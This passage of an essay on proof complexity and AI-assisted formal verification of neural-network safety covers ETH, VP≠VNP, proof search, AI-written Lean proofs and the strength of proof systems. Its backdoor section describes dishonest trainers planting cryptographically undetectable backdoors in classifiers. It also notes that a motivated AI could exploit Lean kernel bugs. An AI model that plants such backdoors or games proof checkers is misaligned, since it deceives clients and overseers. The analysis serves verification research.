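OpenAI's paper states no constants, and they matter a great deal here. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's parameter choices to compute how large an input must be before the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version with the best bound searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The version in the main text does the same below 2^(10^10) variables.

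Dias and Lima computed a different threshold, the size at which the paper's proven running time drops below 2^n. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the total number of variables and clauses must exceed 2^(10^9). For random 3-CNF formulas with about 4.26 clauses per variable, the density at which they switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable, n must exceed 2^(5 × 10^11).

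No computer could store such a formula, so for every formula that anyone will ever write down, the proof from the previous section is no better than a table of all 2^n assignments. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical satisfiability solvers.

Even if all the constants were small, applying the algorithm to a neural network would pose another problem, because one must first encode the network as a formula. At a fixed numerical precision, the standard encoding adds variables for the intermediate results of each multiplication and addition, so the number of variables is proportional to the number of weights. Case splitting, by contrast, requires at most 2^r cases for a network with r ReLUs.

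A dense network with r ReLUs in a fixed number of layers has on the order of r² weights. The formula has a bounded number of clauses per variable, and for such formulas OpenAI has a slightly better bound, with exponent O(n/√log n). Substituting r² for n gives an exponent of about r²/√log r. This is far larger than the exponent of r for plain case splitting, so the new bound is worse.

For example, two layers of 500 ReLUs have 1,000 ReLUs in total and 250,000 weights between the layers. Even with only one variable per weight and a hidden constant of 1, the new bound is about 2^71,000, compared with 2^1,000 cases. Neither proof would fit in any computer, but the bound for the supposedly faster method is far larger.

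A better encoding would not fix this, at least among formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. Such a formula with v variables takes on the order of v log v bits to write down. It has to record r² independent weights, so v must be at least on the order of r²/log r, and the exponent is still far above r.

The comparison changes for sparse networks. With W weights, the new exponent is about W/√log W, which is less than r only if each ReLU has fewer than about √log W incoming weights on average. For a network with a billion ReLUs, the average must be below five, again assuming one variable per weight and no hidden constant.

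The same thing happens in other fields. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the algorithm beats the standard 2^n simulation of an n-qubit quantum circuit only if the number of gates grows more slowly than n√log n. That excludes Shor's factoring algorithm and most other quantum algorithms of interest. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers graph problems whose solutions must be connected. The natural encoding for a graph with n nodes needs about n log n variables, which is enough to cancel the gain.

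### VP ≠ VNP, and what experts now expect

The next major result matched theorists' expectations. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published Lean-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture and an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

It concerns two ways of computing a number from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables have more terms, but the permanent is always the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. The determinant can be computed quickly, but computing the permanent is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

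*VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow's account of the result, explains that Anthropic's proof covers algebraic circuits, which compute an answer from the entries and fixed constants using only addition and multiplication. Computing the permanent of an n × n table with such a circuit takes at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) operations, where Ω(...) again hides a constant factor. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow only slightly faster than polynomials. For n = 1,000,000 and a hidden constant of 1, Anthropic's bound is about n^2.7, while the best known method takes around 2^n operations.

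According to Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*, many experts regarded this result as a prerequisite for proving P ≠ NP. The column described P versus NP as still open on 3 December 2026. The result does not bear directly on proof length, because a checker can do much more than add and multiply.

Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after ETH was refuted, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. OpenAI then proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that the fastest possible method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^2.25 operations. Aaronson had never expected it to be much easier to prove that the exponent is above 2 than to prove P ≠ NP. In a blog post of 25 November 2026, he wrote that he now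 felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

Fortnow disagrees about the timing. Early in November he wrote that P versus NP requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. On 3 December, after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, he told readers in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

Neither of them gives a probability for NP ≠ coNP in these posts. NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP, so anyone who shares Aaronson's 96% for P ≠ NP should give NP ≠ coNP at most 96%. The difference between the two probabilities is the probability of the middle world, where short proofs exist but are hard to find. A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out the first world, which has the remaining 4%, but not the middle one.

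AI has also begun to produce results on proof length itself. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (Conneryd, 2026) describes two AI-assisted advances in 2026, by Braun and by Pang, and adds a third, whose proofs ChatGPT-6 Astra and ChatGPT-6.1 Sol mainly conceived. This third result shows that some random formulas have no polynomial-length refutations in a restricted proof system that can count remainders. Conneryd also proves that the same method, applied to these formulas, cannot extend the result to the next level of that system. Proving NP ≠ coNP would require a superpolynomial lower bound for every proof system, including those nobody has thought of yet.

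## Proof search: the cost that AI can reduce

When a short safety proof exists, someone still has to find it. Complexity theory has hardness results about finding proofs too, but they restrict a good prover much less than the limits on proof length do.

### Gödel's question

In March 1956 Kurt Gödel described the problem in a letter to John von Neumann. A machine can try every string of n symbols to settle whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof of that length. Gödel asked how fast the work has to grow with n for the best possible machine. If the work grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. They could choose an n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking about the question further.

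The modern version of this is bounded proof search, where the task is to find a proof of a given statement in at most m symbols. Deciding whether such a proof exists is in NP, because the proof confirms a "yes". m must be written in unary for this to hold, because in binary the proof could be exponentially longer than the input, as with the step limits for loops.

The problem is NP-hard for any reasonable proof system that covers unsafe networks as well as safe ones. If a network has a counterexample, the counterexample gives a short proof that one exists, and if it has none, a sound system has no such proof of any length.

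If P = NP, a program could solve bounded proof search in time polynomial in m and the size of the statement. But this would not shorten the proofs themselves, some of which are long, such as those for some safe loops with a binary step limit. A prover needs at least enough time to write its proof down, so the best we can hope for in general is a running time polynomial in the length of the shortest proof.

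In 1973, Leonid Levin described a prover that is in one sense the best possible. It runs all other programs side by side and checks any proofs they produce. A program of ℓ bits gets a share of about 2^−ℓ of the computing time, so Levin's prover is slower than that program by a factor of about 2^ℓ. Complexity theory usually ignores constant factors like this one, but for an AI model whose weights take up a trillion bits, the factor is 2^(10^12). Much of what AI adds to proof search therefore does not show up in a theory that ignores constants.

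### Automatability

A proof system is automatable if some program can find a proof of any provable statement in time polynomial in the statement's size plus the length of its shortest proof in that system. The program may not find the shortest proof, but the proof it finds can be at most polynomially longer, because the program must write it out within that time.

Theorists have studied this question most closely for resolution, a proof system with a single rule: from "A or x" and "B or not x", infer "A or B". To prove a formula unsatisfiable, one applies the rule until it gives the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. The four conditions from the earlier example ("u or v", "if u, then w", "if v, then w" and "not w") take four steps:

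1. "Not u, or w" and "not w" give "not u".
2. "Not v, or w" and "not w" give "not v".
3. "u or v" and "not u" give "v".
4. "v" and "not v" give the empty clause.

Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in *Automating Resolution Is NP-Hard* (2019) that no program automates resolution unless P = NP. They turn any 3SAT formula F into a second formula, R, which encodes the claim that F has a resolution refutation of a certain polynomial length. The variables of R describe this supposed refutation line by line.

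If F is satisfiable, R is false and has a short refutation. Take an assignment that satisfies F. It makes every clause of F true, and each resolution step leads from true clauses to another true clause, so every line of the supposed refutation is true. But the last line is the empty clause, which is false. If F is unsatisfiable, Atserias and Müller show that a suitable version of R has no refutation of less than exponential length. (It may have none at all, since R may be true.)

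A program that automated resolution could therefore decide 3SAT. We would give it R, run it for a polynomial number of steps, and check whether it had found a refutation. The theorem also applies to programs that don't find the shortest refutation, because finding one polynomially longer would still be enough to decide 3SAT.

Similar results exist for stronger systems, including Frege systems, the usual textbook rules for propositional logic. Around 2000, Maria Luisa Bonet, Toniann Pitassi and Ran Raz showed that a program that automated Frege systems could also quickly factor a large class of numbers.

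### What the hardness results leave to a good prover

NP-hardness means that every fast program fails on some formulas. Atserias and Müller use formulas that each describe a hypothetical refutation of another formula, and the short refutation of the first depends on a hidden satisfying assignment of the second. Few engineers need to refute such formulas. Solvers based on conflict-driven clause learning, whose runs amount to resolution proofs, regularly handle formulas from chip design with millions of variables.

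Branch-and-bound proofs are also easier to find than resolution proofs in general, because they are trees. Suppose a network has m ReLUs and a safety proof with S cases. The top split divides the cases between two branches, so one branch has at most S/2 of them. A prover can try fixing each ReLU, both on and off, and look for a proof of the resulting problem with at most S/2 cases. When it finds such a proof, it fixes that ReLU to the other setting and continues. The remaining problem still has a proof with at most S cases, provided that fixing a ReLU never makes the bounds worse.

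Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi analysed this method for resolution trees in 1996. For a network with m ReLUs and a proof of S cases, the same calculation gives at most about m^(2 log₂ S) steps. With 1,000 ReLUs and a proof of 1,000 cases, that is about 10^60 steps, compared with 10^301 on/off patterns. In 2021 Susanna de Rezende proved that no program finds resolution trees much faster than this in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is unproven.

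No computer can carry out 10^60 steps, but a prover that always chose the right ReLU to split would need only about 2,000, one for each node of the tree. The extra steps come from not knowing where to split. A program can learn to choose splits from examples, and no theorem rules out it learning to do this well on the networks people build.

### A short safety proof that is hard to find

A ReLU network can encode the earlier question about prime factors. For a number M and a limit k, we start with a circuit that multiplies two binary numbers a and b, and require that the product is M and that a is between 2 and k. We can write the circuit and these conditions as a 3SAT formula with one variable for each wire, and Sälzer and Lange's method turns the formula into a ReLU network. The network is safe exactly when M has no factor between 2 and k.

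With M = 91 and k = 7, the network is unsafe, and the counterexample encodes 7 × 13. With k = 6, it is safe. The factorisation proves this because 7 and 13 are both prime, so every factor of 91 above 1 is at least 7.

The proof is just as simple for a number too large to factor by hand. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a public challenge, into two 125-digit primes. This took about 2,700 core-years (years of work by a single processor core). The corresponding network is safe for k = 10^100. Checking the factorisation takes seconds. The checker must also confirm that the network encodes multiplication, but that work grows only polynomially with the network's size.

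There might be another short proof that doesn't reveal the factors. But a prover that quickly found either a proof or a counterexample for every M and k could factor any number. It would set k to the middle of the range where the smallest factor could lie, discard half the range, and repeat. About 415 rounds would be enough for a 250-digit number. So if factoring is hard, no fast prover can find all of these short proofs.

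Whether a short proof exists also depends on the checker's rules. A proof in Lean can use the theorem that every number has only one prime factorisation. A checker that accepts only case splits might have no short version of an argument that relies on this theorem, just as some simple proof systems have no short proofs of basic facts about odd and even numbers.

How much computation the search takes depends on who is searching and with what, but the proof is equally long in every case. A large quantum computer could find the factors quickly with Shor's algorithm, and whoever chose the two primes knew the proof from the start.

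### Backdoors that no efficient prover can rule out

A dishonest developer can use a secret of this kind against a verifier. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and colleagues consider a client who pays a company to train a classifier. In one of their constructions, the network's first layer computes random features, using weights that the trainer draws at random and keeps fixed. A dishonest trainer draws these weights from a slightly different distribution, so that a small secret change to any input flips the sign of nearly every feature and therefore the classification.

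Distinguishing the two distributions is as hard as certain lattice problems that much of modern cryptography relies on. If those problems are hard, the client cannot tell in feasible time whether the network has a backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. A related construction works for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

Suppose that honestly trained networks of this kind resist small changes to their inputs, and that an efficient prover could prove this for a fair share of them. A sound checker would never accept such a proof for a backdoored network, because that network does not resist small changes. Running the prover and then the checker would therefore distinguish honestly trained networks from backdoored ones, which the assumption rules out. So under that assumption, no efficient prover, AI or otherwise, can find these proofs for a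 fair share of honestly trained networks.

Unlike the theorem on resolution, this result covers typical networks from a training process that people might use, but it applies only to the search for proofs. If a network has a backdoor, the secret change gives a short proof that the network is unsafe. Someone who knows the secret can easily write this proof down, but finding it without the secret is infeasible. An honest network may or may not have a short proof of safety, because the cryptographic assumption limits only what efficient programs can find.

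The result also depends on the lattice problems staying hard, and a capable AI might find a fast way to solve them. In the meantime, a client could require the random numbers to come from a source that the trainer doesn't control, since the dishonest trainer tampers only with those numbers.

### What AI provers had done by December 2026

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts that it came with only a four-page note, in which he said he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

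Nobody had to understand the proof to accept it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Experts had vetted that statement beforehand. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed this division of labour for safety proofs, but nobody had tried it at this scale before.

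Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, have allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann proof address this risk because they have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Aaronson also notes that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed a retraction, while several without one had.

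AI systems have also translated long human proofs into Lean:

- Claude completed the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, writing some 14 million lines, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports.
- Dozens of AI agents, directed by staff at the company Axiom Math, took 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the length as about 43.1 million lines. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.
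- The Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, became some 16 million lines, according to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

These translations show less about search than the Riemann proof does, because the published arguments already gave the intermediate results to aim for. The provers still had to fill in every step the originals left out, and sometimes repair the original argument. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports an issue in one published argument, which the Lean proof avoids by taking another route. A general-purpose AI has also converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct, according to slides from Lean (2026).

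*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measures ten AI-generated proofs that OpenAI published, which total 20.6 megabytes of Lean. A person needs to read only 0.263% of the code, chiefly the definitions and statements, to judge whether the proofs prove what OpenAI said they prove. Reading a statement can still take expertise. Lean gives the zeta function an arbitrary value at a point where the function is undefined. If that value had been zero, an earlier Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis would have been trivially false.

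### How long AI-written proofs are

The classification of finite simple groups takes about 2,900 lines of Lean per page of the original, and the Stacks Project about 2,100. These ratios make the AI systems look wordier than they are, because research papers skip routine steps and rely on older results that a formal proof has to include.

Comparisons of human and AI-written Lean code show smaller differences. *Lean Census* (2026) compares three human-written libraries with four AI-written ones. The median proof has 10 to 17 tokens in the human libraries and 22 to 49 in the AI-written ones, where a token is a single word or symbol of code. The difference appears throughout the range of proof lengths, so a few very long proofs don't explain it. The AI-written proofs also state more intermediate claims, with 0.81 to 3.22 per theorem compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written proofs.

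Lean expands the text of a file into a proof term, which spells out every logical step, and then checks that term. A one-word command that calls an automatic procedure can expand into a very long term. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and measured their proof terms.

Aryal measured how well the proofs reuse their own parts. If a proof uses the same 100-step argument 50 times, writing it out each time takes 5,000 steps, while proving it once as a lemma and citing it 50 times takes about 150. The AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the savings available from such reuse, and those in Mathlib achieved 73%. Among proofs that call no automatic procedures, the figures were 55% and 86%. Intermediate claims lengthened 40% of the AI-written proofs and 13% of those in Mathlib.

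Aryal also found that the AI-written proofs are longer mainly because they call more automatic procedures. Mathlib is an unusually polished standard of comparison because its contributors review and tidy every proof before accepting it.

AI agents may also write long proofs because they rarely delete anything. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) replayed the histories of nine human Lean projects and at each point asked an AI agent to take the next step. People removed definitions 8 to 86 times as often as the agents did. Between 59% and 92% of the definitions the agents changed contained an explicit placeholder for a missing proof, compared with 19% for people. The instruction to take the next step was vague and may have favoured filling gaps, and the models tested (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2)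 were no longer current by the end of 2026.

### How far the proofs shrink

Five days after the release of the Riemann proof, a group at Anthropic working with Claude published two much shorter versions. The compact one has 112,827 lines, about 150 times shorter than the original. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to build on a powerful cloud server, while the new version took one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine.

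Deleting unused material could not have shortened the proof this much. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 14.6-million-line version of the original that volunteers had consolidated. The main theorems depend, directly or indirectly, on 94.8% of its definitions and lemmas, and removing everything else would save only 2.8% of the lines. The paper compared this version with a 478,591-line version based on the more readable of Anthropic's two editions. Of the 26,018 definitions and lemmas in the shorter version, only 47 match one in the longer version by name and statement. The average length of a definition or lemma is almost the same in both, about 13.5 lines, but the shorter version has 33.5 times fewer of them. It is unclear how much of the underlying mathematics changed, because the same lemma can be written in very different words.

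Work on smaller proofs supports the same conclusion. *LeanPolish* (2026) describes a program that shortens proofs through small, automatically checked edits. On eight problems, it removed 2.7% of the tokens from proofs by the AI system Seed-Prover and 1.2% from proofs by another system, AxiomProver. In *Par for the Proof*, Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead let an AI model rewrite 60 Lean proofs from several sources, not all of them AI-written. The model proposed new versions and Lean measured each one, with a budget of three dollars per proof.

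| Proofs | Method | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, consolidated version | Deleting everything the main theorems don't use | 2.8% of lines (estimate) |
| Eight problems, two AI provers | Small automatic edits | 1.2% and 2.7% of tokens |
| 60 Lean proofs from mixed sources | AI rewriting | 80% of tokens on average |
| Riemann hypothesis, original version | Rewriting by people and AI | 99.4% of lines |

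Shortening a proof means searching for a shorter proof of the same statement. In experiments by Rao and colleagues, the results depended on how many attempts the agent could make within its budget. When half-price computing let it test more candidates for the same money, the average reduction rose from 78.9% to 80.5%. Giving the agent more information or a more structured procedure did not help. The length of a published proof therefore depends partly on how much someone spent on shortening it.

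### Why these are not the lengths of shortest proofs

Each published proof gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof. Between 20 and 25 November 2026, the known upper limit for the Riemann hypothesis fell by a factor of about 150, but the length of the shortest proof stayed the same. The shortest proof could be a thousand or a hundred thousand lines on top of Mathlib.

To show that a proof is the shortest, one has to show that no shorter string of symbols is a proof of the same statement. The claim that a statement has no proof of at most m symbols is a "no" answer to bounded proof search. If NP ≠ coNP, some true claims of this kind have no short proofs themselves, so a prover that found the shortest proof might still have no practical way to show that it is the shortest.

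The record also includes only theorems whose proofs a prover has found and a computer has checked, so statements whose shortest proofs are astronomically long can never appear in it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that human mathematics is a special region where layers of definitions can shorten proofs exponentially, and that most true statements allow much less compression. It concludes that even AI agents a billion times faster than people would have to stay where proofs compress well, because they couldn't handle a proof of 10^100 steps either.

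Safety statements are also much longer than the statements of famous theorems. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and mathematicians have spent more than 160 years building concepts for it. The statement that a network is safe includes every one of its weights, perhaps billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has comparable concepts for describing what those weights do.

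## How a stronger proof system can shorten a proof

The limit on proof length that follows from NP ≠ coNP holds for every proof system, but which networks it affects depends on the system's rules. A safety property that takes astronomically many steps to prove in one system may have a proof of a few lines in a stronger one. An AI prover that can use the stronger system can avoid the weaker system's limits.

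### The parity network

Let n be an odd number, and let x₁, ..., xₙ be inputs between 0 and 1. Consider a network that computes

N(x) = |2Σxᵢ − n| + 2Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ)

The safety property is that N(x) is always at least 1. The first term is zero only when the inputs add up to n/2, and the second is zero only when every input is 0 or 1. The two terms can't both be zero, because n/2 is not a whole number. With three inputs, (1, 1, 0) gives 1 + 0 = 1 and (1, ½, 0) gives 0 + 1 = 1.

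Since min(x, 1 − x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1) and |t| + t = 2 ReLU(t), the formula simplifies to

N(x) = n + 2 ReLU(2Σxᵢ − n) − 2Σ ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)

This is a network with one hidden layer and n + 1 ReLUs.

The proof that the network is safe takes a few lines. Rounding each xᵢ to the nearest whole number rᵢ moves it by min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ), so rounding them all changes 2Σxᵢ by at most 2Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ). N(x) is therefore at least |2Σrᵢ − n|, which is at least 1 because 2Σrᵢ is even and n is odd. The same proof works for every odd n.

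A branch-and-bound proof has to do without this idea. In each case it must bound the output without knowing whether the ReLUs it has not yet split are on or off, and the standard method considers each of them on its own. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the method keeps three facts about its output v:

- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ z
- v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities describe a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that no other linear inequalities in v and z can improve on the triangle if all we know about z is l and u.

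For ReLU(2xᵢ − 1), the input lies between −1 and 1, and the third fact becomes v ≤ xᵢ. In the actual network, xᵢ − v equals min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ). The relaxation allows v = xᵢ, so this difference can be zero for any xᵢ. At (1, ½, 0), the true output is 1, but the relaxation allows 0.

Suppose n = 101 and a case has fixed at most 50 inputs to the upper side (xᵢ ≥ ½) and at most 50 to the lower side. If the upper inputs are 1, the lower inputs are 0, and the rest are chosen so that the total is 50.5, then the relaxed output is 0. The method therefore cannot prove that the output is at least 1, and the case stays open. Splitting the ReLU that depends on the sum doesn't help, because these inputs satisfy 2Σxᵢ = n, which is the boundary between its two settings and belongs to both.

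A case is proved once 51 inputs are on the same side. If they are on the upper side, 2Σxᵢ − 101 is at least 1 minus twice the total distance of those inputs from 1, and the second term of N offsets the amount subtracted. The same argument works for the lower side.

Every case therefore needs at least 51 splits, and a tree in which every branch is that deep has at least 2^51 cases, about 2 × 10^15. The splits work like a best-of-101 series of games, which ends when one side has 51 wins, so the exact number of cases is the number of ways such a series can go. That is the binomial coefficient C(102, 51), about 4 × 10^29. Splitting the inputs in a different order doesn't change this number, so no AI can find a shorter proof under these rules.

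The example adapts an integer program that Robert Jeroslow published in 1974, in which each xᵢ must be 0 or 1 and 2Σxᵢ must equal an odd number n. *U-Examples* (Hosseini, 2026), a survey of worst cases for optimisation methods, reports that branch-and-bound needs 139 nodes to show that Jeroslow's program has no solution for n = 7, and more than a billion for n = 31. The formula for the network gives C(8, 4) = 70 cases for n = 7, which matches the survey's figure because a binary tree with 70 leaves has 139 nodes.

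### Two cases instead of 10^29

Jeroslow's program becomes easy if the prover can split on the sum of the variables. As Hosseini notes, the sum is either at most (n − 1)/2 or at least (n + 1)/2, and both cases contradict the equation, so three nodes are enough.

This split would miss inputs whose sum lies in between, because the network's inputs need not be whole numbers. The on/off settings of its ReLUs, however, are whole numbers. Let dᵢ be 1 if ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) is on and 0 if it is off. Standard integer-programming encodings of this ReLU include two inequalities that link its output v to dᵢ: v ≤ dᵢ and v ≤ 2xᵢ − dᵢ. Together they imply that xᵢ − v is at least |xᵢ − dᵢ|, and adding everything up gives N(x) ≥ |2Σdᵢ − n|.

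For n = 101, either at most 50 of these ReLUs are on or at least 51 are. In both cases |2Σdᵢ − 101| is at least 1, which completes the proof. A checker can confirm each case with linear arithmetic. The only new rule lets a proof split on how many ReLUs are on, as well as on whether one particular ReLU is on.

The short proof would still work if the weights had small errors. If the errors change the output by at most 0.1 anywhere, the output is still at least 0.9. The relaxed output in the open cases also changes only slightly, so branch-and-bound would still need an enormous number of cases to prove that the output stays above ½.

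The parity network shows that a verifier's failure to find a proof in its own system is weak evidence that no short proof exists. But this network was built around an obvious reason for being safe, and a trained network may not have one.

### The pigeonhole principle

The best-known example in logic is the pigeonhole principle, the fact that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. As a formula, it has a variable pᵢⱼ for each pigeon i and hole j, which is true if pigeon i is in hole j. One set of clauses puts every pigeon in some hole, and the other prevents any two pigeons from sharing a hole. Together the clauses are unsatisfiable, and there are only about n³/2 of them.

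In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution refutation of this formula has at least cⁿ steps, for some fixed c > 1. This was the first exponential lower bound for unrestricted resolution. Resolution can only combine two clauses at a time, and clauses cannot concisely express "at most seven of these are true".

Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that one extra rule removes the difficulty. Extended resolution lets a proof introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a formula. Cook's proof uses such variables to remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon vacated. The new variable qᵢⱼ stands for "pᵢⱼ, or both pᵢₙ and pₙ₊₁,ⱼ". The new variables describe n pigeons in n − 1 holes, and the proof derives the clauses of that smaller problem from the larger one. Repeating this leads to two pigeons in one hole, which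 is a contradiction. The refutation takes on the order of n⁴ steps.

Counting can also shorten the proof. In the cutting planes proof system, each line is an inequality between whole-number variables, and a proof can add inequalities, multiply them by positive numbers, and round. Take three pigeons and one hole, and let p, q and r each be 1 if the corresponding pigeon is in the hole and 0 if it isn't. The clauses give p + q ≤ 1, p + r ≤ 1 and q + r ≤ 1. Their sum is 2(p + q + r) ≤ 3, so p + q + r ≤ 1½, which rounds down to p + q + r ≤ 1 because the left side is a whole number. Similar steps show that each hole has at most one pigeon. Adding these inequalities over all n holes gives a total of at most n, which contradicts the total of at least n + 1 from the clauses that put every pigeon in a hole.

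Rounding also proves that N(x) ≥ 1 for the parity network. If N(x) were below 1, the inequality N(x) ≥ |2Σdᵢ − 101| would put Σdᵢ strictly between 50 and 51. Rounding these two bounds gives Σdᵢ ≤ 50 and Σdᵢ ≥ 51, which contradict each other.

### A ladder of proof systems

One proof system simulates another if it can prove everything the other can, with proofs that are at most polynomially longer. Cutting planes simulates resolution, Frege systems simulate cutting planes, and Lean simulates them all. The table lists the main systems roughly in order of strength.

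| Proof system | What a proof may do | Statement known to need very long proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-bound with triangle bounds | Split one ReLU at a time and add up linear inequalities | Parity network |
| Resolution | Combine two clauses | Pigeonhole principle |
| Cutting planes | Add inequalities and round them | Clique and colouring |
| Branch-and-bound with general splits | Split on any inequality between whole numbers | Clique and colouring |
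| Frege | Reason about any propositional formula | Open |
| Extended Frege | Also abbreviate formulas by new variables | Open |
| Lean | Use general mathematics | Open |

The clique and colouring statement is that if k nodes of a graph are all connected to each other, nobody can colour the graph with k − 1 colours so that connected nodes always differ. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1997 that cutting planes needs exponentially long proofs of this statement. His method turns a short proof into a small circuit that distinguishes graphs with k such nodes from graphs that can be coloured with k − 1 colours. The circuit is monotone, so adding an edge can never change its answer from "has k such nodes" to "can be coloured". Earlier theorems show that no small monotone circuit can distinguish these two kinds of graph.

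Splitting on arbitrary inequalities, the rule that made the parity network easy, has limits too. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021) describes an earlier exponential bound for such trees, but the problem used to prove it takes exponentially many inequalities to write down. Gläser and Pfetsch (2023), in *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation*, proved the first bound of this kind for problems with a short description. For integer programs that take L bits to write down, the tree needs at least 2^Ω(L^(1/12 − ε)) nodes for every ε > 0. This grows faster than any polynomial, but very slowly at first. If we ignore ε and the hidden constant, the bound for a trillion-bit problem is only about 2^10 nodes.

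The clique and colouring statement is a version of the pigeonhole principle, with the k nodes as pigeons and the colours as holes. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that Frege systems have polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole principle, because their formulas can express counting. Frege systems therefore also have short proofs of the clique and colouring statement.

For decades nobody could prove a superpolynomial lower bound for Frege systems on any statement. Pudlák's method is unlikely to work for these systems, because if it did, the factoring result by Bonet, Pitassi and Raz described earlier would yield a fast factoring algorithm. Theorists have had more success with Frege systems whose formulas may nest "and" and "or" only to a fixed depth, and the AI-assisted results of 2026 extend this work. These restricted systems are much weaker than unrestricted Frege systems, and Lean is stronger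 still.

So every specific lower bound in the table applies to a system that an AI prover could avoid. But a stronger system does not give every hard statement a short proof. Gläser and Pfetsch also show that certain random formulas, with clauses of about log n terms, almost always need trees of exponential size even with general splits. These formulas have no known structure, such as counting or parity, that a stronger system could exploit, and nobody knows how to refute them briefly in any system. They are among the main candidates for statements that are hard in every proof system.

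Statements about whole classes of networks can also have short proofs in strong proof systems. In *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, Myrisiotis (2026) considers the claim that a network with whole-number weights and K hidden layers cannot compute the maximum of more than 2^K numbers. For each fixed K, a suitably bounded version of this claim has polynomial-length proofs in a system related to extended Frege that allows quantifiers, and a fast program can write them down. The proofs use a geometric argument that mathematicians had already found.

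### Is there a best system?

In 1989 Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák studied whether some proof system simulates all others. Such a system is called optimal, and nobody knows whether one exists. If NP = coNP, an optimal system exists, because some proof system is then polynomially bounded.

If NP ≠ coNP and an optimal proof system exists, some infinite family of safe networks would lack short proofs in that system, and therefore in every other system. If no optimal system exists, then for every proof system there would be another with far shorter proofs for some family of networks, and provers could keep improving their rules forever.

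Krajíček and Pudlák's work also shows that a stronger proof system amounts to Lean with one extra axiom. Let Q be any sound proof system for network safety, and suppose a network has a short proof in Q. With the extra axiom, Lean can then prove the network safe in three steps.

1. Write out the run in which Q's checker accepts the proof. This takes polynomial length.
2. Apply the axiom, which is that every network Q's checker accepts is safe.
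3. Conclude that this network is safe.

So Lean with this axiom simulates Q. If Lean can prove the axiom, then Lean simulates Q without adding it, because the proof of the axiom has a fixed length and works for every network. New rules can therefore shorten Lean's proofs by more than a polynomial factor only if Lean cannot prove that the rules are sound.

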